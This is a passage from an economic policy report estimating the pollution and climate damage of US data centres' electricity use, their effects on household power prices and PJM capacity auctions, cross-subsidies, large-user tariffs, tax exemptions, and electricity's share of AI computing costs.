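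Damage from air pollution takes more steps to calculate, because the harm depends on who breathes it. Power stations emit fine particles directly, and their sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides form more particles in the air. The AP4 computer model estimates how far this pollution travels and how much it raises particle concentrations in each county. It then calculates extra deaths as N(1 − e^(−βx)), where N is the number of deaths in a normal year, x is the rise in particle concentration and β measures how strongly death rates respond to it. In a county with 10,000 deaths a year, a rise of 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre causes about 3 extra deaths a year if β is 0.006.

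Muller values each death at about $10 million, based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The $10 million figure comes partly from surveys and partly from wages in dangerous jobs, so Anderson's objection to using those wages applies here too. Muller leaves out illness to avoid counting the same person as both sick and dead.

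On these assumptions, data centres used 251 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and caused $24.6 billion of damage, $20.0 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from air pollution. Data centres in Texas and Virginia caused 30% of the total. The people harmed often don't live near the data centres, because the pollution comes from power stations and does the most damage where it reaches big cities.

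### What buyers would pay if the price included the damage

In six of the ten states whose data centres do the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour is greater than the average commercial price of electricity.

| State | Average commercial price per MWh | Damage per MWh | Price plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $106 | $66 | $172 |
| Texas | $86 | $89 | $175 |
| Virginia | $95 | $92 | $187 |
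| Nebraska | $88 | $140 | $228 |
| Ohio | $116 | $129 | $245 |
| Iowa | $110 | $152 | $262 |

If electricity prices included the damage, Oregon's power would be the cheapest in the table, though it now costs more than Virginia's and almost as much as Iowa's. For a data centre that pays the average price and spends a tenth of its budget on electricity, total costs would rise by about 6% in Oregon, 10% in Virginia and 14% in Iowa. Companies would then have a reason to build elsewhere as well as to compute less.

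The last column is not the full marginal cost, because the present price already includes charges for wires and other fixed costs. Suppose one more megawatt-hour costs an Iowa utility $60 to supply, including the cost of new power stations. Adding the $152 of pollution damage brings the full marginal cost to $212, so the present price of $110 is $102 too low. If the state added a $152 tax to the utility's present charges, the price would be $50 too high. The present gap is bigger than $102 for a data centre that pays less than the average commercial price.

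Muller's figures also include damage that power stations already pay for through pollution permits. If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and buys permits at $20 a tonne, its customers already pay $8 of the $76 of climate damage from each megawatt-hour. The correction is larger if a cap on emissions is binding, because a plant that emits more to supply a data centre has to buy permits from somebody who then emits less, so total emissions under the cap do not rise. Neither correction would change the national total much, because Texas, Ohio, Iowa and most other high-damage states do not charge power stations for carbon dioxide.

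### The social cost of carbon

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists model the world's climate and economy twice, the second time with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. They convert the additional harm in each future year, such as lost crops, flooding and deaths from heat, to a value today and add up the results. The total depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 3% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 today, compared with $138 at 2%.

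Muller takes the $190 figure from a 2023 estimate by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used a rate of about 2%. Muller then tests the result with a 2021 federal estimate of about $50, which used a rate of 3%. The EPA estimate also used more recent research on the damage. The table also shows the result for two other values.

| Value per tonne | Climate damage, 2025 | Total with air pollution | Total per MWh |
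|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $4.6 billion | $18 |
| $50 | $5.3 billion | $9.9 billion | $39 |
| $85 | $8.9 billion | $13.5 billion | $54 |
| $190 | $20.0 billion | $24.6 billion | $98 |
| $283 | $29.8 billion | $34.4 billion | $137 |

The IMF researchers used the $85 figure. The highest figure is an average that Frances Moore and colleagues calculated in 2024 by combining estimates from 147 studies. Academic estimates have generally risen over the past decade, but they still vary widely.

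Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that set the government's figure and withdrew its estimates. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the legal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, published in October, reviews an EPA rule that ends some of the carbon limits on fossil-fuel power stations. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) criticise the agency's accounting in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, written for NRDC, which campaigns for such limits.

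Valuing the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at zero is hard to defend, since it implies that climate change does no harm. A low value is easier to defend if a government counts only damage inside its own borders, as the first Trump administration did when it used roughly $1 to $7 a tonne. But the full marginal cost includes damage abroad. Among worldwide estimates, $50 a tonne now looks low, although reasonable people can still disagree about how much weight to give damage in the distant future.

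### Average and marginal emissions

The efficiency rule uses marginal emissions, those from the plants that run harder to meet extra demand, which can differ greatly from Muller's regional averages. Suppose a region gets 80 units of power from dams and reactors and 20 from a coal plant that emits 1 tonne per unit, for an average of 0.2 tonnes per unit. A new data centre needs 10 units. The dams and reactors already generate all they can, so the coal plant supplies all 10, and emissions rise by 10 tonnes instead of the 2 implied by the average. The average overstates the increase in a region where coal plants always run at full output and cleaner gas plants meet extra demand.

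Oregon's $66 is probably one of the less reliable figures for this reason. Its grid region has many dams, which lower the average but have no extra water to use when somebody builds a data centre. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that gas plants often meet extra demand in the United States, and coal plants less often. Kay and colleagues simulate each hour with and without data centres and find that the added demand often shifts generation to plants with higher emissions. Even *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which uses averages, recommends marginal methods for deciding where and when to run a new site.

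This choice may affect the national total less than one might expect. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber's *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026) uses marginal rates for 13 regions. Its results for data centres opening between 2024 and 2030 imply roughly 0.48 tonnes of carbon dioxide and $8 of air-pollution damage per megawatt-hour. Muller's results imply 0.42 tonnes and $18. With carbon dioxide valued at $190 a tonne, the totals are about $100 and $98 per megawatt-hour. The marginal method gives more climate damage and less health damage, and the differences almost cancel. The close match may be partly luck, since the studies use data from different years.

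Marginal rates describe how existing plants respond this year, but a data centre that runs for 20 years also affects which plants utilities build and close. The marginal rate overstates the damage if the data centre's demand leads to new solar farms, and may understate it if that demand keeps an old coal plant open. Han and colleagues report that data-centre growth is already delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions.

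Both methods miss power that data centres generate for themselves. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes a pollution hotspot that such turbines created across state lines. The International Energy Agency says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that about 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

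### Three estimates of the harm to health

Two other teams have estimated the deaths caused by air pollution from data centres' electricity. Han and colleagues use regional averages, as Muller does, but also count illness and pollution from backup generators. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead models which power stations respond to the demand and how their emissions react as they move through the atmosphere (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*).

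| Study | Year | Electricity use | Deaths a year | Air-pollution damage | Climate damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | 2025 | 251 TWh | about 460, at $10 million each | $4.6 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | $6.7 billion | not counted |
| Han and colleagues, low growth | 2028 | 325 TWh | 705 | $11.7 billion | not counted |
| Han and colleagues, high growth | 2028 | 580 TWh | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | not counted |
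| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | grid power only | 650 | no money value | not counted |

The $20.9 billion isn't directly comparable with Muller's $24.6 billion, because it covers harm to health alone, in a year when data centres might use more than twice as much electricity. Per megawatt-hour, Han and colleagues put the harm to health in 2023 at $38, about double Muller's $18. They count more kinds of harm and use projected emissions that reflect the rules in force in May 2018. Muller uses 2025 data for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides and 2021 data for the other air pollutants, which is a better basis for judging the present grid.

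Chen and colleagues attribute 513 of the deaths to fine particles and 137 to ozone. Their total is about 60% higher than the 401 deaths that Han and colleagues attribute to grid power in the same year. The effects are greatest in the Midwest, where coal plants meet much of the extra demand and ammonia in the air helps particles form. Chen's estimate is stronger evidence of how the power system responds than a regional average, and it suggests that the averages understate the deaths. If Chen's team modelled about 176 terawatt-hours of demand and the death rate per terawatt-hour stayed the same, there would have been about 925 deaths in 2025. Muller's total would then rise to about $29 billion, so even doubling the deaths changes the total much less than choosing $190 a tonne instead of $50.

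The people harmed often live far from the data centres. Han and colleagues estimate that the pollution cost the average American household about $47 in 2023, and households in the worst-affected county about seven times as much. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in Virginia.

### How much of the damage comes from AI

Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the damage to AI, assuming AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use. Newer figures suggest this share is far too low.

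The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Kauf's presentation for the agency, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), gives growth of 40% for conventional sites. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused sites used about 169 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 35% of the total (solving 3A + 1.4(485 − A) = 950, where A is their 2025 use).

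At 35%, AI's share of the $24.6 billion is $8.6 billion. That is probably a little high, because a quarter of Muller's total comes from cryptocurrency mining, which most estimates of data-centre electricity leave out. Applying the 35% only to the rest gives $6.5 billion. With carbon at $50 a tonne instead of $190, the two estimates would be about $3.5 billion and $2.6 billion. All these figures are based on the assumption that American data centres have the same mix of AI-focused and conventional sites as the world's. They also include all the damage from AI-focused sites and none from conventional ones, though some AI-focused sites do other work and conventional sites run some AI.

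AI's share is rising quickly. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest Berkeley estimate, projects that American data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI servers taking 55% of that, not counting the electricity used to cool them. If each megawatt-hour still did $98 of damage, those servers would cause $35 billion of damage a year. A cleaner grid would reduce that figure, but the damage per megawatt-hour would have to fall by more than three quarters to bring it back to $8.6 billion.

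### Whether buying clean power reduces the damage

Technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other industry, and Kauf notes that they have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants and for new types of reactor. The estimates above reflect these contracts only where they have made the regional grid cleaner. Han and colleagues leave the contracts out because clean power in one place may do little for people who live downwind of a coal plant in another.

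Suppose a data centre in Iowa uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its owner pays for a new wind farm in Oregon that generates the same amount. The company could report that all its electricity is clean. But at Muller's average damage rates for each state, the data centre's electricity causes $15.2 million of damage in Iowa, and the wind farm prevents only $6.6 million in Oregon. The purchase offsets about half of the climate damage but only a fifth of the health damage.

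To reduce pollution, a contract also has to change which power stations run. Paying for a wind farm that nobody else would have financed does this, and so does reopening a closed reactor. A contract with a running reactor does so only if the plant would otherwise have closed or cut its output. A solar farm also cannot replace the coal power that a data centre uses at night. The purchases therefore probably reduce the damage, but by less than the companies' own accounts suggest. *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists report, argues that the country could meet data centres' demand mainly with clean energy while phasing down fossil fuels. Making the whole grid cleaner would avoid the problem of tracing each contract's effects.

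Han and colleagues propose moving computing to places where electricity does less harm. They simulated this for one technology company's 13 American sites, letting each use up to 1.5 times its usual energy. Taking health into account cut the estimated harm from $393 million to $292 million a year, and the company's energy costs fell by 3%. Minimising carbon emissions alone increased the harm to health by about 3%, because the sites with low-carbon power were often not the ones where pollution did least damage to people. The simulation is only illustrative, since few companies have that much spare capacity.

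Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that about 97% of the projected growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 comes from growth in computing and 3% from changes in where companies build. They infer that steering data centres to better sites would do little. But their figures are based on the sites companies have chosen while pollution is mostly free, so they do not show how much companies would gain from choosing differently if they had to pay for the damage.

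### What would narrow the range

The dollar value placed on a tonne of carbon affects damage estimates the most, and data about data centres cannot settle what that value should be. Raising it from $50 to $190 adds $14.7 billion to Muller's total. Better research on climate damage would help, but part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give future people. Studies could at least report tonnes emitted separately from dollar damages, so that readers can apply their own value.

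Electricity use is much easier to measure. Utilities already meter every large site, but the readings are private, so researchers have to estimate. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues had power capacities for only about half of the sites in their data. Smith and colleagues' estimates imply about 234 terawatt-hours in 2025 without cryptocurrency mining, compared with about 200 in Muller's data. If sites ran at 75% of capacity instead of 55%, Muller's total would rise by $9 billion. If operators published hourly use, the output of their own generators and the location of the clean power they pay for, researchers could use a model like Chen and colleagues' to estimate which power stations respond to the actual demand. They would also need to model the construction of new power stations and delayed closures of old ones, which matter more the longer a data centre runs.

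## Whether other customers and taxpayers pay for data centres

Electricity bills leave out the harm from power station pollution, but many Americans worry more about the bills themselves. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank, cites polls in which the share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. There is little evidence that data centres raised prices in the years up to 2024, and they may have lowered household rates. Since then, wholesale prices have risen sharply in the PJM grid region, which includes northern Virginia, and data centres are a large part of the reason.

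### Two opposite effects on bills

A new customer helps pay for existing power lines, which lowers other customers' bills. But it also increases demand for power, which raises the wholesale price, and it may need new lines.

Suppose a utility's wires cost 6,000 a year and it buys 1,000 units of power in the bulk market at 4 each. With one rate for everyone, it charges 10 a unit. A data centre then buys another 200 units. The wires now cost 5 a unit instead of 6, so everyone pays less as long as the bulk price rises by less than 1. At a bulk price of 4.50 the rate falls to 9.50, and at 6 it rises to 11. If the utility also has to build lines costing 900 a year, the wires cost 5.75 a unit, and the rate falls only if the bulk price rises by less than 0.25.

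Extra demand raises the wholesale price of electricity at first because grid operators have to run more expensive plants. The price can fall back once companies build new plants. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, by Asa Watten, John Bistline and Geoffrey Blanford, derives that in the long run, if utilities can build freely, extra demand lowers the average rate whenever the fuel and capacity needed to supply one more unit cost less than the current average. Watten and colleagues think nearly all of the United States met this condition in the past decade. It is harder to meet now because gas turbines are on back order, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled.

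### Household rates up to 2024

States where electricity demand grew quickly have not had the biggest rate rises. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy E3's review of 11 studies, cites a comparison in which Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases. California and New York had the largest rate increases, while their demand fell. But companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so the comparison does not show that data centres kept rates down.

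Watten, Bistline and Blanford get around this problem by using the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 to help predict where companies built data centres. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres tend to follow the cables, but the 1947 planners could not have been responding to today's electricity prices. After allowing for each state's population, economic output and region, Watten and colleagues estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household electricity rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. The range of uncertainty is a reduction of about 0.1% to 1.2%.

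Using their estimate for the whole decade, they calculate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6%. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and implies a cut of about 3%.

The highway plan never changes, so it cannot be used to compare a state with itself over time, and simpler methods that make that comparison find almost no effect. The result also requires that highway length has no other connection with electricity rates. States with long highways are often large, and may have more room for cheap power plants. The estimate hardly changes when the researchers allow for new wind, solar and gas capacity, which answers part of this objection. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its money from electric utilities. Utilities gain when demand grows, so independent confirmation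 is more valuable.

Other studies of retail prices find small increases. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California compared utilities from 2015 to 2025. A doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with household prices 0.62% higher, or less than $1 a month, according to an NCEA brief that Hiatt co-wrote. The effect appeared mainly at co-operatives and city-owned utilities. Ryu and Hiatt found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. Beer and colleagues report that a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average rise in rates after a county got its first data centre.

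Ryu and Hiatt's retail figures are associations, and a fast-growing area may attract data centres and also have rising costs for unrelated reasons. Even if data centres caused the whole 0.62%, that would be a tiny part of the more than 30% rise in household prices since 2020.

### Bulk prices across the country

Data centres have had a clearer effect on wholesale prices. Kay and colleagues revised their model of the country's electricity markets in October 2026, and now estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia by 2025. Their March version put the national figure at 2 to 6%. They lowered their 2028 forecast, from a range of 20 to 50% in March to 12.3% in the scenario they now prefer. The new version allows regions to trade power, within the limits of the lines between them, which spreads the price increases to places with few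 data centres.

The cost of energy makes up about half of a retail bill, so if utilities passed on the whole 6.9%, household rates would rise by about 3.5%, or 0.6 cents on a rate of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting any saving on the wires. The model also holds the supply of power stations fixed, so it estimates the effect before anyone builds a plant in response to the new demand, whereas Watten, Bistline and Blanford try to include that response.

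Building new electricity supply quickly seems to greatly limit how much data centres raise power prices. In the March version, Kay and colleagues found that data centres had added about $5 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices in the region that includes northern Virginia, but less than $1 in Texas, which has the second-largest amount of data-centre capacity. They attribute the small effect in Texas to its rapid construction of new supply.

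### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM pays power plants to be available at peak demand, and sets the price in an auction. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) |

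At $325 per megawatt-day, a kilowatt of capacity costs about $119 a year. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $356 a year if its supplier passed on the full price, compared with $32 at the 2024/25 price. Many households pay less because their utility owns power plants or has long-term contracts. For that reason, PJM (2026) warns that the latest auction's total of $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

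PJM's independent market monitor calculates how much lower capacity auction costs would have been without data centres. It attributes to them $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the latest auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total across the last four, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Most of this is for data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that unbuilt data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction.

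Others blame different causes. Beer and colleagues calculate that growing demand, mainly from data centres, accounts for about half of the jump from $28.92 to $269.92, and that plant closures and new market rules account for the rest. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), whose firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival to PJM's model, argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

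These claims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a region has 6 units of spare capacity, data centres add 5 units of demand and closures remove 5 units of supply. The region is now 4 units short and the price rises sharply. With only the data centres or only the closures, it would have had 1 unit to spare. Analysts can therefore attribute the whole increase to either cause, so the shares they assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

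Capacity is also only part of the cost of bulk power, which rose in PJM from $43.5 billion to $67 billion in 2025 (Utility Dive, 2026). Utility Dive's figures imply that energy contributed about $14 billion of the increase and capacity about $8 billion. By late August 2026, costs had reached $56.7 billion, up 46% on a year earlier. Data-centre load made up 9% of the 2026 total, or about $5 billion, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026).

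### Why high prices have not ended the shortage

High prices for capacity should attract new power plants, but so far few have come. PJM's demand forecast for 2028/29 rose by about 2,000 megawatts, while the July 2026 auction drew only about 525 megawatts of new resources, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). A new gas turbine takes five to seven years to arrive, and an investor who orders one cannot know how many of the planned data centres will open.

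Crosier and colleagues also show that a company that already owns plants may lose money by building another. Suppose it sells 10,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 each and earns $1 million. If adding 500 megawatts lowers the price to $95, the company earns $997,500, so its revenue falls even before it pays for the new plant. A company with no other plants would not have this problem, but would face the same delays and uncertainty.

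The monitor estimates that the price cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions. The cap also keeps the price from reflecting how scarce capacity has become. The latest auction cleared at the cap and still left the region short of its reliability standard. Once the price reaches the cap, a further shortage raises the risk of blackouts instead of the price, and a data centre that adds to that risk does not pay for it.

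PJM has asked federal regulators to approve a separate "backstop" auction to fill the capacity shortfall. PJM says the auction's success depends on states protecting retail customers from having costs shifted onto them (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The market monitor and state ratepayer advocates want PJM to postpone the regular auction planned for December 2026 until it takes data centres out of its forecast. They argue that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

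### What Texas households might pay

Texas has no capacity auction, but building data centres on a very large scale could still raise bills there. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects that would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, which uses 2023 weather, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the May to October peak season. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more a month. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents of the rise and new transmission lines for 0.52 cents.

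The result depends on the weather, ranging from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years. It also assumes that developers build everything they have announced, but even a quarter of that load would still raise the wholesale part by 0.67 cents. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres cuts the total increase to 0.92 cents, because less power has to travel over crowded lines. This figure leaves out the extra harm if the plants pollute the air near homes.

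Texas divides the cost of its transmission lines among customers according to their demand during four summer peaks. New data centres could avoid being counted by switching to their own generators at those times, and the household increase would then be 1.87 cents. But data centres that reliably stop drawing power at the peak also need less transmission, so part of their saving would be fair.

### Why the estimates differ

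The studies measure different prices at different times:

| Study | Place and period | Price | Effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2015–2024 | Household rates | 0.4% lower for each 10% of extra capacity |
| Ryu and Hiatt | United States, 2015–2025 | Household rates | 0.62% higher when a utility's capacity doubles |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, by 2025 | Wholesale power | 6.9% higher |
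| PJM's market monitor | PJM, last four auctions | Capacity payments | $29.4 billion more |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 forecast | Household costs | 1.64 cents per kWh higher |

Timing explains much of the disagreement. The highway study ends in 2024, and PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Average electricity rates rose roughly in line with other prices from 2021 to 2024, then rose 2.5% more than inflation in 2025. In *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, Storrow (2026) suggests that data centres may have begun to outgrow some regional grids in 2025.

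Spare capacity explains much of the rest, because a new customer costs little to serve where plants and wires are underused. Retail rates also lag behind wholesale prices, because regulators have to approve changes and many suppliers buy power in advance. Data centres may well have lowered household rates for most of the past decade, therefore, and now be raising them in PJM.

### Higher prices and cross-subsidies

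A cross-subsidy exists only when a customer pays less than the extra cost of serving it, so a higher bill alone does not prove that there is one.

Suppose a utility's customers pay 100 a year, 60 for power and 40 for wires. A data centre then connects to the grid. Its power costs 15, and it needs a new line that costs 10. The bulk price of power also rises, so the other customers' power now costs 66. The total cost is now 131.

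If the data centre pays 28, it covers its power, its line and 3 of the cost of the old wires. The other customers pay 103. They are 3 worse off, but they are not subsidising the data centre, because it pays 3 more than it costs to serve. If the regulator instead spreads the cost of the line so that the data centre pays only 4 of the 10, the data centre pays 19 and the other customers pay 112. Of their extra 12, 6 goes to generators and 6 is a cross-subsidy to the data centre.

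Kay and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the extra money generators receive is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. The rest pays for real costs such as fuel. In regions where one regulated utility owns the plants, they expect the transfer to return to customers eventually, because regulators limit the utility's profit. In competitive markets, the generators keep it.

The losses that a new data centre imposes on other electricity customers may be temporary. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, model a market in which the electricity price just covers the cost of fuel and capacity. When a large data centre arrives before anyone can add capacity, the price rises and existing users cut back. They recover their losses later only if the data centre finances the capacity it needs and doesn't have too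 much bargaining power.

Evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres is weak. A study for Virginia's legislature found no shift of costs from data centres to households or small businesses. A study of Amazon's data centres in four utilities' territories found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. In a review, Beer and colleagues conclude that no quantitative study has shown other customers subsidising data centres. But their firm did both of those studies, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review. They also say that few quantitative studies exist and that the risk of cost shifting is real.

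Future costs give more reason for concern. In the Texas model, the new lines needed only because of data centres cost $2.7 billion a year. The data centres would pay about $0.8 billion of this, and other customers would pay the remaining $1.9 billion. The data centres would also pay part of the cost of existing lines, which would offset some of the added cost to other customers.

PJM's forecasts create a similar risk. Suppose PJM buys 110 units of capacity because it expects data centres to need 10 of them, but the data centres never open. The other customers then pay for 110 units and use 100, unless PJM can sell the surplus. Leaving planned data centres out of the forecast avoids this cost, but the region will be short of capacity if they do open.

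### Special tariffs for large users

A utility can reduce these risks by setting separate tariffs for very large customers. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Typical terms include a minimum monthly payment, a contract of more than ten years, an upfront contribution to construction and a fee for leaving early. Many tariffs also require collateral, so that the utility can collect if the customer fails.

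Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. A new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it says it will need, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. If the charge were $15 a month per kilowatt, a company that booked 100 megawatts but used only 40 would pay about $1.28 million a month, instead of the $600,000 it would owe for the power it used. This discourages developers from reserving power they may never use, which makes the utility's forecasts more reliable.

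An exit fee makes a company pay if it leaves. In the earlier example of a $100 million line, a $50 million fee on closure would remove the expected cost to other customers, provided the company could still pay it.

Minimum payments weaken a data centre's incentive to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. One that must pay for at least 85 megawatts saves nothing on this charge by cutting its peak from 80 to 60. The utility can restore the incentive by paying the data centre to cut back during shortages. Tariffs of this kind also don't stop a new customer from raising the wholesale price for everyone else.

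Data centres can also get favourable terms. Crampes and Estache note that data centres in many South-East Asian countries pay 7% less on average than a typical industrial customer. If they are no cheaper to serve, that discount is a subsidy.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, President Trump signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies promised not to pass the cost of powering their data centres on to other customers. When Crampes and Estache wrote later that month, nobody had said how the pledge would work in practice.

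A company could pay for its data centre's power lines and still raise the price of power for everyone in the region. In the Texas model, this higher price accounts for 68% of the increase in household costs. Most of that effect should disappear if the company also pays for as much new generation as the data centre uses, and the plants open when the data centre does. Companies that did not sign have not promised to do this, and state regulators decide how utilities divide their costs among customers.

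The Senate's moratorium bill sets a stricter test because it bans any increase in consumers' bills. In the example above, the data centre that pays 28 arguably keeps the pledge, but it would fail the Senate test because other customers' bills rise by 3. The pledge is therefore closer to the efficiency rule.

### Tax exemptions

Taxpayers can pay part of the cost of data centres even when other electricity customers do not. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia's exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the legislature's audit commission.

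These exemptions can save a data centre more than halving its electricity price would. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre buys $3 billion of servers every five years. At a sales tax of 6%, the exemption saves it $180 million every five years, or $36 million a year. If it runs at full power and pays $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs $61 million a year, so halving the price would save it about $31 million.

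Some tax exemptions for data centres don't distort investment. Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing what firms buy from one another applies to servers as much as to any other input. If a state exempts all business equipment, data centres get no special advantage. But exempting only their equipment encourages companies to put money into computing that would have produced more elsewhere.

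States defend the exemptions as a way to attract investment. Kay and colleagues cite work by Antonio Gargano and Marco Giacoletti, who found that state incentives meaningfully change where companies build and how much they invest, without a matching increase in local technology jobs. But a state can still lose revenue by offering an exemption. Suppose it attracts ten data centres, each of which would owe $20 million a year in sales tax and pays $10 million in other taxes. With the exemption, the state collects $100 million. If four of the ten would have come anyway, the state would have collected $120 million from those four without the exemption. The exemption raises revenue only if at least seven of the ten came because of it. The gain can also go to a different government, since the state gives up the sales tax while counties collect the property tax.

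Moving a data centre from one state to another adds nothing to the national tax base, and it can raise the cost of power. In the March version of their model, Kay and colleagues calculated where computing would go if the only aim were to minimise the cost of generating electricity with existing plants. The region that includes northern Virginia would have less than 1% of the computing, compared with its actual share of 39%. Companies have good reasons to be there, such as fast connections and skilled workers, but a tax exemption that draws more of them to Virginia adds demand in one of the places where extra demand raises electricity prices most.

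### What the contracts would show

Other customers make up the difference when a data centre pays less than the extra cost of serving it, including the risk that the company leaves early. The public rarely has the figures to calculate whether a particular data centre receives this cross-subsidy. An analyst would need its rates for energy and peak demand, the amount of power it has reserved, its minimum payment, its collateral and its exit fee. They would also need to know which lines and plants the utility would not have built without it, and what they cost.

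Utilities and regulators already hold much of this information, and could protect commercial secrets by publishing it after a delay or combining several customers' figures. For PJM, the most useful step would be to check whether each data centre in the forecast has a signed contract and a deposit. That would show how much of the $6.2 billion for unbuilt data centres paid for capacity that somebody had committed to use.

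## Whether computing is worth its full cost

A data centre that pays for every power line it needs may still not pay for the harm that power-station pollution does to other people. Charging for that harm would raise the cost of AI by only about a tenth, because AI companies spend far more on chips than on electricity. The same charge could double the cost of bitcoin mining.

### Electricity's share of the cost of AI

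A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. At about $100 of pollution damage per megawatt-hour, close to Muller's average, that comes to nearly $0.9 billion a year.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with one gigawatt of computers costs $8.5 billion a year, including the price of the equipment, spread over its working life, and the return that investors require. Servers make up 60% of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch assumes that the site uses 71% of its capacity on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14% to the computers' power use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would then use 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. At $98 per megawatt-hour, the damage would be about $695 million, equal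 to 8% of the total cost.

Other estimates differ mainly in the price of chips and how long they last. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the construction cost at $47 billion per gigawatt and the yearly power bill at $1.3 billion, which implies about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In October the research firm Bernstein estimated a construction cost of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The last two rows of the table spread the construction cost evenly over six years, add the $1.3 billion power bill, and leave out investors' return.

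| Estimate for one gigawatt | Yearly cost | Electricity's share | Damage as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main case | $8.5 billion | 7% | 8% |
| Epoch AI, computers last 3 years | $13 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, computers last 7 years | $7 billion | 8% | 10% |
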